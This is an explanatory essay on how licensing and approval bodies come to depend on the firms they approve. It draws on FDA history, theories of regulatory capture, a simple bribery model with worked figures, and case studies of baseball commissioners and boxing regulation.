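# Keeping licensing regulators independent of the firms they approve, from sports commissioners to AI releases

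## What approval bodies do and how they come to depend on applicants

An approval body is any public or private body whose consent a firm needs before it may operate, compete or release a product. Examples include drug and aviation agencies, sports commissions, private certifiers and, since 2026, the bodies that vet AI models before release. The firm, owner or developer that asks for consent is the applicant. An approval body is independent of its applicants when it follows the evidence and the rules, regardless of how an applicant could help or harm it. Independence is hard to arrange because the body deals with the same firms year after year and commonly needs their information, and often their money.

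### A gate before the event

An approval body decides before an activity begins. A firm may not sell a drug or fly an aircraft until the body consents, and the firm has to produce the evidence. Later enforcement, such as inspections, fines, recalls and lawsuits, starts once the product is in use, and an agency or an injured customer then has to show what went wrong.

American drug law began with enforcement and added approval before sale later. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 gave officials no power to review a drug before it was sold, as The Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* recounts. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat, after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested it for toxicity, and it contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The Food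 and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the stock, but more than 100 people had died by the time they recovered it, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI models much as aviation regulators license aircraft. In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) defines approval regulation by two powers. The regulator can compel a firm to experiment on its product, and it can veto the product's entry to the market or withdraw it afterwards. Many licensing schemes have a veto, but approval regulation is distinct in tying the veto to the experiments, which produce information that buyers would otherwise lack. In the paper's model, this information makes people more willing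 to buy, even where approval does little to improve safety.

Requiring approval before sale does not always protect the public better than enforcement afterward. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a lower risk class, with lighter requirements. According to a summary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, some rates of harm rose when devices moved from the highest class to the middle one, but rates fell when devices moved from the middle class to the lowest. Rogers's explanation is that FDA clearance had protected firms from lawsuits, and that they took more care once they lost that protection. If that is right, approval gives a firm legal protection as well as permission to sell.

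### Why the gate attracts influence

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter said in WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA* that the FDA's basic power is to determine whether a company can sell a product and make money from it. One decision can therefore be worth a great deal to a single firm, while the harm from a bad decision is usually spread over many people. In an invented example, an approval is worth $500 million to one company and will do $800 million of harm spread over 100 million people. The company can sensibly spend tens of millions to get it. Each member of the public stands to lose $8, which would hardly pay for the time needed to find out that a decision was pending.

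The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that when a policy harms outsiders only slightly, it is not worth their effort to find out about the harm and act on it. An essay in ProMarket (2021) explains that he also took from Mancur Olson, a theorist of collective action, the idea that compact groups of producers organise more easily than scattered consumers.

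The timing of a decision also affects firms' finances. Carpenter (2004) notes in *Protection without Capture* that a delay to one product may cripple a start-up, while an established company can absorb the cost. Firms that are already approved may gain when the body refuses or delays a rival.

The argument fits best where the harm to each person is small or hard to trace. The sulfanilamide deaths were a serious harm with a clear cause, and a new statute followed within a year or so. Organised patients, such as people with AIDS, may also press a drug agency for speed, just as firms do.

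### Five routes of dependence

An approval body can come to depend on its applicants in at least five ways.

- A personal financial stake: the official gains when the applicant gains. An official who owns shares in a drug company and votes on its new drug would be the plain case.
- Hope of a later job: the official may want to work for the firms now under review. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, recall a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator, who left for a vice-presidency at the cable company Comcast just over a year after casting pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions.
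- Institutional funding: the body itself needs the applicants' money, even if no official gains personally. A certifier that lives on fees loses income whenever a firm it has refused goes to a more lenient rival.
- Reliance on the applicant's information and expertise: the firm knows the product best, and often only the firm can test it. A drug agency judges a new drug largely on trials that the company has paid for, and the Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's own staff for many of its findings on the 737 MAX.
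- A duty to promote the industry: the law gives the body a dual mandate, to help the industry grow as well as to police it. An aviation authority with both duties has a reason to count every grounded aircraft as a failure of its other task.

A rule against one of these forms of dependence may leave the others in place. Officials who have sold all their shares still work for an agency that needs fees, and an agency with secure public money still has to read the applicant's test results. Unlike the others, reliance on applicants for information requires no motive, because an honest official who cannot check a claim may accept it.

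Carpenter and Moss describe two other kinds of influence that don't involve favours from the firm. Industry may threaten political or legal retaliation, and years of contact may lead a regulator to think like the firms it regulates. They call the second kind cultural capture, after a chapter by James Kwak, and concede that it is hard to prove.

### Conflict of interest, capture, bribery and political interference

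A conflict of interest is a private or institutional interest that could sway a decision-maker, whether or not it does, so having one is not in itself misconduct. A widely quoted definition from medicine, in the National Academies' *Conflict of Interest* (2009), calls it "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" to professional judgment. The full wording, reproduced in Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest*, includes non-financial interests such as professional advancement, personal recognition, and favours to friends and family.

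Governments tend to use a narrower definition. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, limits the term to private interests that could improperly influence a public official's work. The OECD's *Anti-Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* adds that such a conflict is not itself corruption. Slides from the OECD (2026) distinguish actual conflicts, which exist now, from potential ones, which could arise in a future role, and perceived ones, which a reasonable observer could suspect even where none exist. An agency that depends on its applicants' fees has no conflict under the OECD's definition if no official has a private interest at stake. The broader definition seems more useful for approval bodies because it covers such an agency.

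Regulatory capture occurs when an industry causes its regulator's decisions to favor the industry over the public in a lasting way. Capture involves many decisions, whereas a conflict of interest can exist before an official has decided anything. Bribery is the exchange of something of value for a decision, and one decision is enough. In political interference, the pressure comes from a minister, president or legislator, who may want to help the applicant or punish it. These categories overlap, since a firm can bribe an official directly or pay for a politician's campaign and let the politician pressure the official.

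The commissioner who went to Comcast had an actual conflict of interest if they already had such a job in mind when voting. If they didn't, a reasonable observer might still suspect one. Carpenter and Moss report no agreement to trade votes for a job, which bribery would require, and no pressure from a politician. They call capture plausible in this case but say that this is far from proof.

### Stigler's thesis

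Stigler's 1971 article is the usual starting point for the claim that regulators serve the firms they regulate, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought the same theory could explain them.

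Stigler argued that an industry would rather have the state limit entry than hand out cash, because new firms would take a share of the cash. His example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Half that sum in cash would have been as attractive to the industry if existing refiners had not had to split it with every new one. He therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry, and he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. In return, the industry gives political parties the votes and resources they need, while most voters know too little about the matter to object.

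Stigler's statistical evidence gave his thesis only limited support. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found them looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads ran longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained half the variation between states for four-wheel trucks. For six-wheel trucks they explained about a quarter, and the effect of road quality was not statistically distinguishable from zero (a t-value of 1.15). Stigler called the results of a second test, on when states first licensed eleven occupations, "not robust". Carpenter and Moss also observe that legislatures mostly wrote the rules in both tests. The tests are therefore weaker evidence about an agency that decides case by case.

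Stigler thought that criticising the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railroads was as pointless as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that anyone who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and reward the commissioners on some basis unrelated to their services to the carriers they regulated.

### What it takes to prove capture

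Carpenter and Moss accept that capture is real but argue that scholars and journalists diagnose it too easily. A frequently cited piece of evidence is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general. He advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older it got, the more it would take the railroads' view. The letter is a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, so it does not show what the commission did.

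They ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

1. An account of the public interest that is definite enough for others to challenge it.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Action by the industry, with intent, that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither a motive nor the fact that firms benefited is enough to show that a regulator has been captured. In a 2004 paper, Carpenter modelled a drug regulator that favours nobody and found that large, established firms still did better. A regulator is less uncertain about a firm it has dealt with often and so decides faster, even if that firm's safety record is below average. Large firms also tend to enter a given market earlier, and early entrants get quicker decisions. Stigler had recommended inferring the purpose of a regulation from who gains by it, but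 in Carpenter's model the same pattern of gains appears without capture.

The standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it may lead them to miss real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find proof of industry action hard to pin down. The first requirement is also difficult to apply. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the public interest be taken from the statutes Congress has passed, but an industry may have shaped those statutes too, as Stigler said industries do.

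Carpenter and Moss also disagree with Stigler about the degree of capture. They call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation of the activity, or with a new agency. They call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but some benefit remains. In the book's case studies, which range from the FDA to the Department of Transportation, capture was far from complete, and Carpenter and Moss conclude that safeguards can limit it. They also describe corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Stigler worried that incumbents would use regulation to keep rivals out, but for a body meant to stop dangerous products, approving them too readily is the more pressing concern.

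It is sensible to demand three-part proof before accusing an agency, but that would be a poor test for deciding whether to adopt a safeguard. The risk alone justifies a rule that keeps officials from voting on companies whose shares they own, even if nobody has shown that such a vote went wrong.

### Two kinds of error

An approval body can err by approving something harmful, or by refusing or long delaying something safe. Dependence on applicants mainly makes harmful approvals more likely, at least where no rival is paying for a refusal. Even a body with no ties to any applicant will make both errors, because it decides on incomplete evidence.

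Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff model a product with true quality *x*, read here as the chance that it succeeds in any one trial. Neither the firm nor the regulator ever observes *x*, but the firm has the better estimate, equivalent to having seen θ successes in *n* earlier trials. After two more trials with *s* successes, the estimate becomes (θ + *s*)/(*n* + 2), and the regulator wants it to exceed some threshold *k*.

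Suppose θ = 4, *n* = 10 and *k* = 0.41, and the regulator knows θ, though in the full model it does not. The starting estimate of 0.40 falls just short of *k*. One success in two trials raises the estimate to 5/12, about 0.42, and the regulator approves. Two failures lower it to 4/12, about 0.33, and the regulator refuses. A poor product with a true quality of 0.3 gets at least one success, and so is approved, 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²). A good product with a true quality of 0.6 fails both trials, and so is refused, 16% of the time (0.4²). Real drug trials are far larger, and more evidence makes both errors less likely, but no finite number of trials eliminates them.

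The two errors also have different consequences for the regulator. Victims of a harmful product can name the agency that approved it, but patients who would have done better on a drug still under review may never know it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review of a book on the FDA, argues that this difference gives the agency its own reason to hold back. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, reaches a similar result in a formal model, where a regulator who will be judged in hindsight limits or delays approvals even when no further information is coming. Both accounts explain the regulator's caution without assuming that industry has captured it.

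Some delay is still reasonable because, as Carpenter stresses, approvals are hard to reverse. Waiting for another study therefore has a value that simply comparing present benefits and drawbacks leaves out. This makes approval rates a poor measure of independence, since a body may approve nearly everything because its applicants are careful, or refuse many applications to protect itself.

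## When an approver gives way: a simple model

An approval body relies on people who have seen the evidence, and they can conceal it. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) for any chain of three parties: a principal who wants to know something, a supervisor who can find it out, and an agent whose work the supervisor checks. His examples include a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter, and voters, a government and a regulated firm. In an approval, the principal is the public, the supervisor is the official who reviews the application, and the agent is the applicant.

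### How a hidden payment silences the official

If the principal can see every payment, an easy solution is to pay the supervisor a salary that does not depend on the report. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, and the principal learns whatever the supervisor knows for the price of the salary.

This stops working once the agent can pay the supervisor in secret. In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes parts, an engineer tests a sample of them, and the owner sees only that the parts have arrived. The owner would like to pay the worker less when the sample contains many faults, but then the engineer can report a clean sample and split the worker's extra pay. Tirole concludes that the engineer is useless to this owner, because no salary would make the engineer report honestly. The result is this extreme because the owner never learns the quality of the parts. If faults came to light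 later, the owner could tie the engineer's pay to them. By the same reasoning, officials are easier to hold to account for a poison that kills within days than for a drug that slightly raises the rate of a common disease.

Tirole cites the sociologist Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their workers against management. The studies support Tirole's claim that supervisors hide information, but they are weaker evidence that anyone pays them to.

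Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied the idea to regulation. In their model, Congress regulates a monopoly through an agency. A firm with low costs earns more if Congress doesn't know its costs are low. The agency sometimes finds proof of low costs. It cannot forge this proof, but it can hide it and claim to have found nothing. The model is about a monopoly's prices and costs, but the same logic applies to product approval if the hidden proof is a test result showing that a product is dangerous.

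Laffont and Tirole think cash bribes are possible but uncommon. They list four other ways to influence an agency: later jobs, friendship, sparing the agency public criticism, and help for elected officials who have power over it.

### The condition under which no deal pays

Suppose an official has found evidence that should lead to a refusal, and the firm would like it to disappear. Five quantities matter:

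- *V* is the firm's gain from a wrongful approval.
- *k* is the extra cost of passing one unit of benefit to the official covertly. If *k* = 1, the firm spends $2 for every $1 that the official enjoys.
- *p* is the chance that someone detects the deal.
- *L* is what the official loses on detection, through dismissal, a fine or prison.
- *r* is the official's reward for an honest refusal.

Laffont and Tirole include the risk of legal sanctions in *k*. Here *pL* represents that risk separately, so *k* covers only the waste of paying covertly, for example with a lavish trip that is worth less to the official than it costs.

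If the firm offers a benefit worth *b*, an official who accepts can expect to come out with *b* − *pL*. An honest refusal brings *r*. The official therefore accepts only if *b* is greater than *pL* + *r*. Providing that benefit costs the firm (1 + *k*) times as much, and the firm will not spend more than *V*. So no deal pays when

(1 + *k*)(*pL* + *r*) > *V*.

In an invented example, a wrongful approval is worth $50 million to the firm, *k* = 1, *p* = 0.05, *L* = $2 million and *r* = 0. The official expects to lose $100,000 from a deal (0.05 × $2 million), so would accept any benefit worth more than that. Providing a benefit of $100,000 costs the firm $200,000, far less than the $50 million it gains. Better audits might raise the chance of detection tenfold, to 0.5, but the firm's cost would still be only $2 million. Even certain detection would raise it to only $4 million.

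The firm can gain far more than the official can lose, because the official's loss is limited to one person's career and savings. With *p* at 0.5, a deal would remain profitable unless the official stood to lose more than $50 million or received more than $24 million for each honest refusal.

Penalties on the firm can make up the difference. Suppose that a firm caught making a deal loses the approval before earning anything from it and also pays a fine *F*. The firm's expected gain is then (1 − *p*)*V* − *pF* instead of *V*. If *p* is 0.5 and *F* is $50 million, the expected gain is zero and the firm has no reason to offer anything. If *p* is 0.05, the expected gain is still $45 million. A large fine is therefore a weak deterrent if nobody is likely to discover the deal.

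### What each safeguard changes

If several officials must all sign an approval, the firm needs a deal with each of them. In the example with *p* at 0.5, requiring five signatories raises the total cost from $2 million to $10 million, and the cost would exceed the firm's gain only with more than 25. But some officials would refuse any offer. If one official in five is like this, and the firm cannot tell which, the chance that none of the five signatories would refuse is only 33% (0.8⁵). Approaching an honest official may also expose the scheme, which raises *p*.

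These benefits depend on the signatories being independent. If one chair controls their promotions, the firm may need to win over only the chair. The rule also makes it easier for a rival to buy a wrongful refusal, since one signatory can block a product.

A ban on later jobs affects both *k* and *r*. A job costs the firm little because the firm gets work in return, so *k* may be close to zero or even negative. A ban forces the firm to use more wasteful or more conspicuous favours. The prospect of a job can also make *r* negative. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, as warning that officers who controlled contractors too strictly might damage their chances of a second career. If a refusal costs the official $200,000 in lost prospects, *pL* + *r* in the original example becomes −$100,000, and the official prefers to approve the product even if the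 firm offers nothing. A ban that works brings *r* back to zero.

Laffont and Tirole's main remedy is to reduce the firm's stake in the decision. In their model, Congress does this by moving the monopoly's contract closer to one that reimburses its costs. A low-cost firm then gains less from concealment, but a high-cost firm has less reason to cut its costs. An approval body could instead grant approval in stages, so that each decision is worth less to the firm. This helps most if different people make each decision, because otherwise one deal could cover them all. Liability after approval seems better targeted, since it lowers the value of approval mainly for harmful products. If Rogers is right that FDA clearance protected device makers from lawsuits, that protection raised *V*.

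Laffont and Tirole also find that Congress should pay the agency more when it produces evidence against the firm. This is safe in their model because the agency cannot invent evidence. But real trial results are often ambiguous, and a reviewer paid a bonus for each refusal would have a reason to read them harshly.

Tirole also argues that long relationships help people keep secret bargains, and suggests this as a reason to have independent civil servants who move between posts. The table includes such rotation, along with two safeguards that later sections examine. Removal protection means that an official may be dismissed only for stated causes, such as misconduct. A backcheck is a repeat inspection by a second party.

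| Safeguard | What it moves | How |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate limited to safety | *r* up | A refusal no longer counts as a failure to promote the industry |
| Removal protection | *r* up | An official cannot lose the post for an honest refusal |
| Sale of shares in applicants | *r* up | A refusal no longer lowers the official's own wealth |
| Ban on later jobs | *k* and *r* up | The firm loses a cheap favour, and a refusal no longer harms job prospects |
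| Rotation or random choice of reviewers | *k* up | The firm has less time to build trust, or cannot tell whom to approach |
| Several independent signatories | Number of deals and *p* up | The firm must win over everyone without being reported |
| Backchecks and published reasons | *p* up | Other people can compare the decision with the evidence |
| Penalties on the official | *L* up | The official has more to lose |
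| Staged approval, liability or fines on the firm | *V* down | A wrongful approval is worth less |

Public funding is missing from the table because it mainly affects the finances of the approval body, which are not in the condition.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out what Carpenter and Moss call cultural capture, in which an official sincerely comes to think like the industry. Laffont and Tirole count friendship as a benefit from the firm, but an official who believes in the product needs no inducement. Investigators looking for payments will find nothing, because there is no deal. Crozier's foremen may be closer to this case. He thought that common sense, and even the general interest, often led supervisors to falsify information so that the group they monitored could get by. A second reviewer with a different background might help, but only by bringing a different judgment.

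The model also assumes that the official has the evidence. Laffont and Tirole's agency has the time and expertise to investigate the firm, and the firm needs to hide only what the agency finds. A firm that runs the tests itself can instead win approval by withholding a bad result from the official.

An intermediate case is an official who accepts payment to stop monitoring. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to this case in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. They find that the principal can ignore the danger if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. It remains a concern where tests are slow and expensive, and a later auditor may find no suppressed report because the official never produced a report at all.

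Finally, a firm may put pressure on the agency instead of the official. For example, it can persuade legislators to cut the agency's budget, and an official with nothing personal at stake may give way to protect the agency. Laffont and Tirole note that firms can exert influence through elected officials, but they model Congress as serving the public, which they admit is an oversimplification.

### Approval as a decision about when to stop

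The no-deal condition describes when an official has a motive to give way. Faster decisions for large firms in approval records would not prove that officials had given way, because large firms also do better in Carpenter's 2004 model of a regulator that favours nobody.

Carpenter treats a review as a decision about when to stop gathering evidence. The regulator starts with an estimate of how dangerous a drug is and revises it as trial results arrive. Approval brings a benefit, because patients want the drug, but it also puts the regulator's reputation at risk. Withdrawing a harmful drug later does not repair that reputation, so the regulator treats approval as irreversible.

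The regulator therefore waits until the estimated danger is below the expected benefit by a margin that depends on how uncertain it is. If further results could hardly change the estimate, the regulator has little reason to wait for them.

A firm's past products reduce this uncertainty. In the model, a product's danger has one part that is specific to the product and another that the firm's products share. Suppose each part starts with a variance of 1, where variance measures the regulator's uncertainty. A newcomer's product starts with a total variance of 2. After the regulator has approved ten products from another firm, its variance for that firm's part has fallen to 1/11, so the total for the firm's next product is about 1.09. Trials then reduce the variance according to

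*S* = 1/(1/*v* + *t*/σ²),

where *v* is the starting variance, *t* is the time spent on trials and σ² is the noise in the results. If σ² = 1, the newcomer needs about 0.42 units of trial time to reach the level of certainty at which the familiar firm began.

A regulator's familiarity with a firm can outweigh the firm's poor safety record mainly when approval comes early. In long reviews, the trial results come to matter more than what the regulator knew about the firm beforehand.

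Carpenter assumes that patients press for approval mainly when they have no treatment, which gives drugs that enter a market early an advantage. If a disease affects a million people and each new drug cures half of those still ill, the first drug cures 500,000, the second 250,000 and the third 125,000. The pressure to approve therefore falls with each drug, most sharply after the first. Carpenter's evidence is that AIDS activists protested at the FDA while it was reviewing the drug ddI, but protested at the New York Stock Exchange over the price of AZT, which was already on sale.

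### Telling the two explanations apart

Carpenter suggests several ways to distinguish his explanation from capture. If familiarity is the cause, much of large firms' advantage should disappear when researchers compare firms with the same number of past applications. A firm's safety reputation should also affect its approval times. The advantage of being first should be greatest where patients are well organised, whereas capture theory would predict that it is greatest where producers are well organised.

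Carpenter cites a 1997 study by Olson of drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, which found that firms with more employees, more research spending and more applications had shorter approval times. Carpenter reads this as support for his model, but when he wrote, he was still working on a test to separate the effect of firm size from that of familiarity.

That test might not settle the matter, because a firm with many past applications is well known to the regulator but has also had more time to form the kind of long relationship that Tirole thinks helps people collude. If large firms lose their advantage once researchers account for past applications, that advantage could have come from either familiarity or influence built up over the same years.

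Counting mistaken approvals does not solve the problem either. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a regulator that no firm has captured. A firm in the model knows more about its product than the regulator does and chooses how much to test it before applying. When testing is short, wrongful approvals are still more common among large firms, which can test more cheaply, and wrongful rejections are concentrated among small ones. The pattern reverses when testing is long.

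An agency can be under pressure even when no bribes are known. In Laffont and Tirole's main model, Congress sets the rules so that no bribe is worth paying, but the threat of bribery still leaves the public worse off because the contracts that prevent it give firms less reason to cut costs.

A more informative study would compare applications from the same firm handled by officials with different stakes in the outcome. For instance, researchers could check whether a company's products fared better with reviewers who later joined the company than with those who did not. Ideally, the reviewers would have received their cases at random, but even then the company might have hired people who already thought well of its products.

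## Sports commissioners and the owners who appoint them

The commissioner of Major League Baseball can block a club's deals, but the owners choose the commissioner and write the contract that defines the office. Baseball is therefore a good test of whether an approval body can control the applicants who appoint it. Boxing, horse racing and English football rely to varying degrees on people from outside the sport, which creates different problems.

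### Baseball hires a judge

From 1903, a three-man commission governed professional baseball. Its members were the presidents of the two major leagues and a third man, usually a club owner. According to The Hardball Times' *Can Baseball Get By Without a Commissioner?*, the third member resigned in 1920 after his fellow owners refused to reappoint him. That September, in the Black Sox scandal, an indictment alleged that several Chicago White Sox players had tried to fix the 1919 World Series. In November, the owners unanimously elected Kenesaw Mountain Landis, a federal judge, as sole commissioner.

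*Charles O. Finley & Co., Inc. v. Kuhn* (1978), a judgment of the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, recounts how Landis got his powers. While the owners were drafting his contract, some tried to limit his authority, and he refused the job until they gave up. The agreement they signed in January 1921 let him investigate anything he suspected of harming "the best interests of the national game of baseball" and take whatever preventive, remedial or punitive action he thought appropriate. The owners also waived their right to challenge him in court, and the club presidents signed a pledge to accept his decisions even when they thought he was wrong.

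The owners had reason to expect Landis to be a sympathetic commissioner. Pollack (1999), in *Take My Arbitrator, Please*, describes an antitrust suit that a rival league brought before Landis in 1915. Landis, a keen baseball fan, delayed his ruling for a year, which pushed the rival league to settle, and it folded. He was independent of any single club, but he had already helped the owners as a group.

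After Landis died in 1944, the owners promptly weakened the commissioner's office. They took back their right to sue and barred the commissioner from objecting to anything that complied with league rules, which they wrote themselves. In 1964 they reversed both changes on the advice of the retiring commissioner, Ford Frick.

### Finley v. Kuhn

The league's rules barred clubs from transferring a player's contract without the commissioner's approval. In June 1976 Oakland Athletics owner Charles Finley agreed to sell Joe Rudi and Rollie Fingers to the Boston Red Sox for $2 million and Vida Blue to the New York Yankees for $1.5 million. Rudi and Fingers had not signed contracts beyond that season, so Oakland might soon have lost them for nothing.

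Commissioner Bowie Kuhn held a hearing on 17 June and blocked the sales the next day. He said they would weaken Oakland and let rich clubs buy success at a time when the rules tying players to clubs were already unsettled. Finley sued, arguing that the commissioner could stop a sale only if it broke a rule or involved immoral conduct, and that clubs had sold players for cash before.

The Seventh Circuit ruled for Kuhn, relying mainly on the broad wording of the agreement but also on its history. The owners had limited the commissioner's power from 1944 to 1964, which showed that they knew how to do so when they wanted to. Of the 25 parties to the agreement who testified, 21 said they understood that the commissioner could block a sale that broke no rule. The judges declined to decide whether Kuhn's decision was right.

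The appeals court also upheld the owners' promise not to sue, with exceptions for decisions that break the law, disregard the league's own charter or deny basic due process. One judge, who disagreed with the majority about that promise, wrote that a court could also overturn a decision if the commissioner was biased or acted out of malice. The trial court had found no malice on Kuhn's part.

The ruling protected the commissioner from one angry owner but not from most of the owners acting together, because they could rewrite the contract that gave him his authority.

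### The owners remove Fay Vincent

Fay Vincent became commissioner in 1989 and angered many owners within three years. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincent Resigns as Commissioner* (1992) lists several of the disputes. He had intervened in a lockout of the players and refused to give up the right to intervene in later labour talks. He had ordered a realignment of the National League, and the Chicago Cubs sued over it. He had also tried to curb the power of the television "superstations" that showed some clubs' games nationwide. Some owners also complained that he could not build a consensus. In September 1992 they voted 18 to 9, with one abstention, for a no-confidence resolution that asked him to resign.

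The agreement barred the owners from reducing a commissioner's powers during his term, and Vincent believed he would win in court. He told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that only a commissioner who could expect to serve a full term could make difficult decisions impartially. But his term was due to end in March 1994, and the owners could then rewrite the agreement and elect what he called a figurehead. He resigned four days after the vote, saying he could not govern "without the consent of owners to be governed". He was the third commissioner the owners had forced out early.

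A council of owners and league officials took charge, led by Bud Selig, who owned the Milwaukee Brewers. Newsday reported that he belonged to the group that had sought to oust Vincent. According to the National Baseball Hall of Fame's *The Hall of Fame remembers former Commissioner Fay Vincent*, Selig was acting commissioner until he officially got the post in 1998. He stayed until 2015.

The owners also reduced the powers of the office while it was vacant. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Major League Baseball Reform Act of 1995* (1996), a report on a bill to apply competition law to baseball, says that future commissioners could no longer use the "best interests" power to intervene in labour bargaining, revenue sharing, or the sale and relocation of clubs. Former commissioner Peter Ueberroth called the result "the recipe for a non job".

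A commissioner in this position takes less risk in defying one owner than in defying many. Kuhn stopped $3.5 million of sales by a single club, and most of the other owners who testified accepted his authority. Vincent's decisions on labour and television affected many clubs at once. In the previous section's model, the official's reward for an honest refusal, *r*, falls below zero when the official could lose the job over it.

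### An owner as commissioner

Selig's dual role created conflicts of interest that Landis, Kuhn and Vincent did not have. Sports Business Daily (2015) records that he moved the Brewers from the American League to the National League in 1997, while he was still the club's majority owner. In 2001 the owners voted to eliminate two clubs, widely reported to be the Montreal Expos and the Minnesota Twins.

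Selig then admitted that in 1995 a company controlled by the Twins' owner, Carl Pohlad, had arranged a $3 million loan to the Brewers. CBS News' *Conyers Tells Baseball Boss To Resign* reports the dispute that followed. Baseball had a rule against loans between owners of different clubs unless the commissioner and the other clubs in the league approved. Selig was acting commissioner at the time, so he would have had to approve a loan to his own club. Three former commissioners said the loan was unprecedented and might have broken the rule.

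John Conyers, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called on Selig to resign. He argued that the loan gave Selig a conflict of interest over the Twins' fate and that the Brewers could double their television revenue if the Twins disappeared. Selig replied that the loan came from a lending institution at a commercial rate and that the Brewers had repaid it years before anyone proposed eliminating clubs. He also said the Brewers expected no extra revenue.

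This evidence does not prove that Selig favoured Pohlad or the Brewers, and baseball eliminated neither club. But the commissioner was supposed to judge such questions on behalf of the whole sport, and here he had to defend his own finances first. AccessWDUN's *More loan troubles in baseball* (2002) adds that Selig had pre-approved a loan from a Pohlad company to a business owned by the head of the Colorado Rockies.

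In 1995 Senator Alan Simpson proposed letting baseball keep its unusual exemption from competition law only if the sport appointed an independent commissioner by a set procedure. The Senate Judiciary Committee rejected his amendment by 11 votes to 6.

### The case for letting owners choose

The leagues have a reasonable defence of this arrangement. Owners bear much of the cost of bad decisions, because fans who think games are fixed will stop paying to watch. This gives owners a reason to hire someone strict, as they did after the Black Sox scandal. A commissioner also needs the clubs' cooperation to get anything done, which Vincent acknowledged when he resigned despite expecting to win in court.

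Pollack also argues that commissioners are better placed than judges or outside arbitrators to know what protects a sport's integrity. He therefore urges the baseball and basketball players' unions to accept the commissioner's final word on discipline, as players in American football did when he wrote.

Marvin Miller, who led the baseball players' union, argued that a commissioner whom the owners hired and paid could not judge disputes between owners and players impartially. In 1970 the union won the right to take most grievances to an outside arbitrator, although the commissioner still decided those that involved the integrity of the game.

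The change mattered in 1975, when two pitchers challenged the reserve clause, which let clubs keep players indefinitely. The arbitrator, Peter Seitz, ruled that a club could renew an unsigned player's contract for only one year. Kuhn could have tried to take over the case as a threat to the game's integrity, but he feared damaging relations with the union, and one of the owners' negotiators warned him of a strike. Nobody knows how he would have ruled, though he had spent years trying to keep the reserve system defensible.

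The owners' stake in good decisions is a useful safeguard against match-fixing, which hurts owners as well as fans. It is a weaker safeguard when owners gain at the expense of players, or of a city that loses its club. Drug and aircraft regulators more often face cases where firms gain at others' expense, because the people harmed by an unsafe product are mostly outside the industry.

### Boxing's divided authority

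Professional boxing in the United States has no single league or commissioner. State commissions, whose members are public officials, license boxers and promoters and supervise bouts. Private groups called sanctioning organisations rank boxers, award world titles and collect fees from title bouts.

Promoters do not appoint state boxing commissioners, but they can move a bout to another state, so a commission that refuses a fight may lose the revenue. The Professional Boxing Safety Act of 1996 limits such moves. It generally stops boxers from fighting in one state while another has suspended them for an injury, a recent knockout or a failed drug test.

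Rankings are an obvious target for bribery, because a high ranking can give a boxer the chance to fight for a title. In 1999 federal prosecutors charged Robert Lee, the president of the International Boxing Federation (IBF), with taking bribes from promoters and managers in return for better rankings. Promoters testified that they had paid, but the jury acquitted Lee of racketeering and most other charges. It convicted him of offences including money laundering and tax evasion, and he went to prison.

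Congress passed the Muhammad Ali Boxing Reform Act in 2000, while the case was under way. Together with the 1996 Act, it separates the main roles in the sport:

- Members and staff of state commissions may not work for or take money from anyone who sanctions or promotes bouts, or who has an active financial interest in managing or promoting boxers.
- A promoter may not have a financial interest in managing a boxer, and a manager may not have one in promoting a boxer. This firewall covers boxers in bouts of ten rounds or more, with an exception for boxers who manage or promote themselves.
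- Officers and employees of sanctioning organisations may not take payments or gifts from promoters, managers or boxers, apart from published fees and gifts of trivial value.

The firewall exists because a manager is supposed to bargain with the promoter on the boxer's behalf. The rules on sanctioning organisations prohibit payments like those alleged in the IBF case, but an organisation that depends on fees from title bouts still has a reason to favour boxers who attract large audiences.

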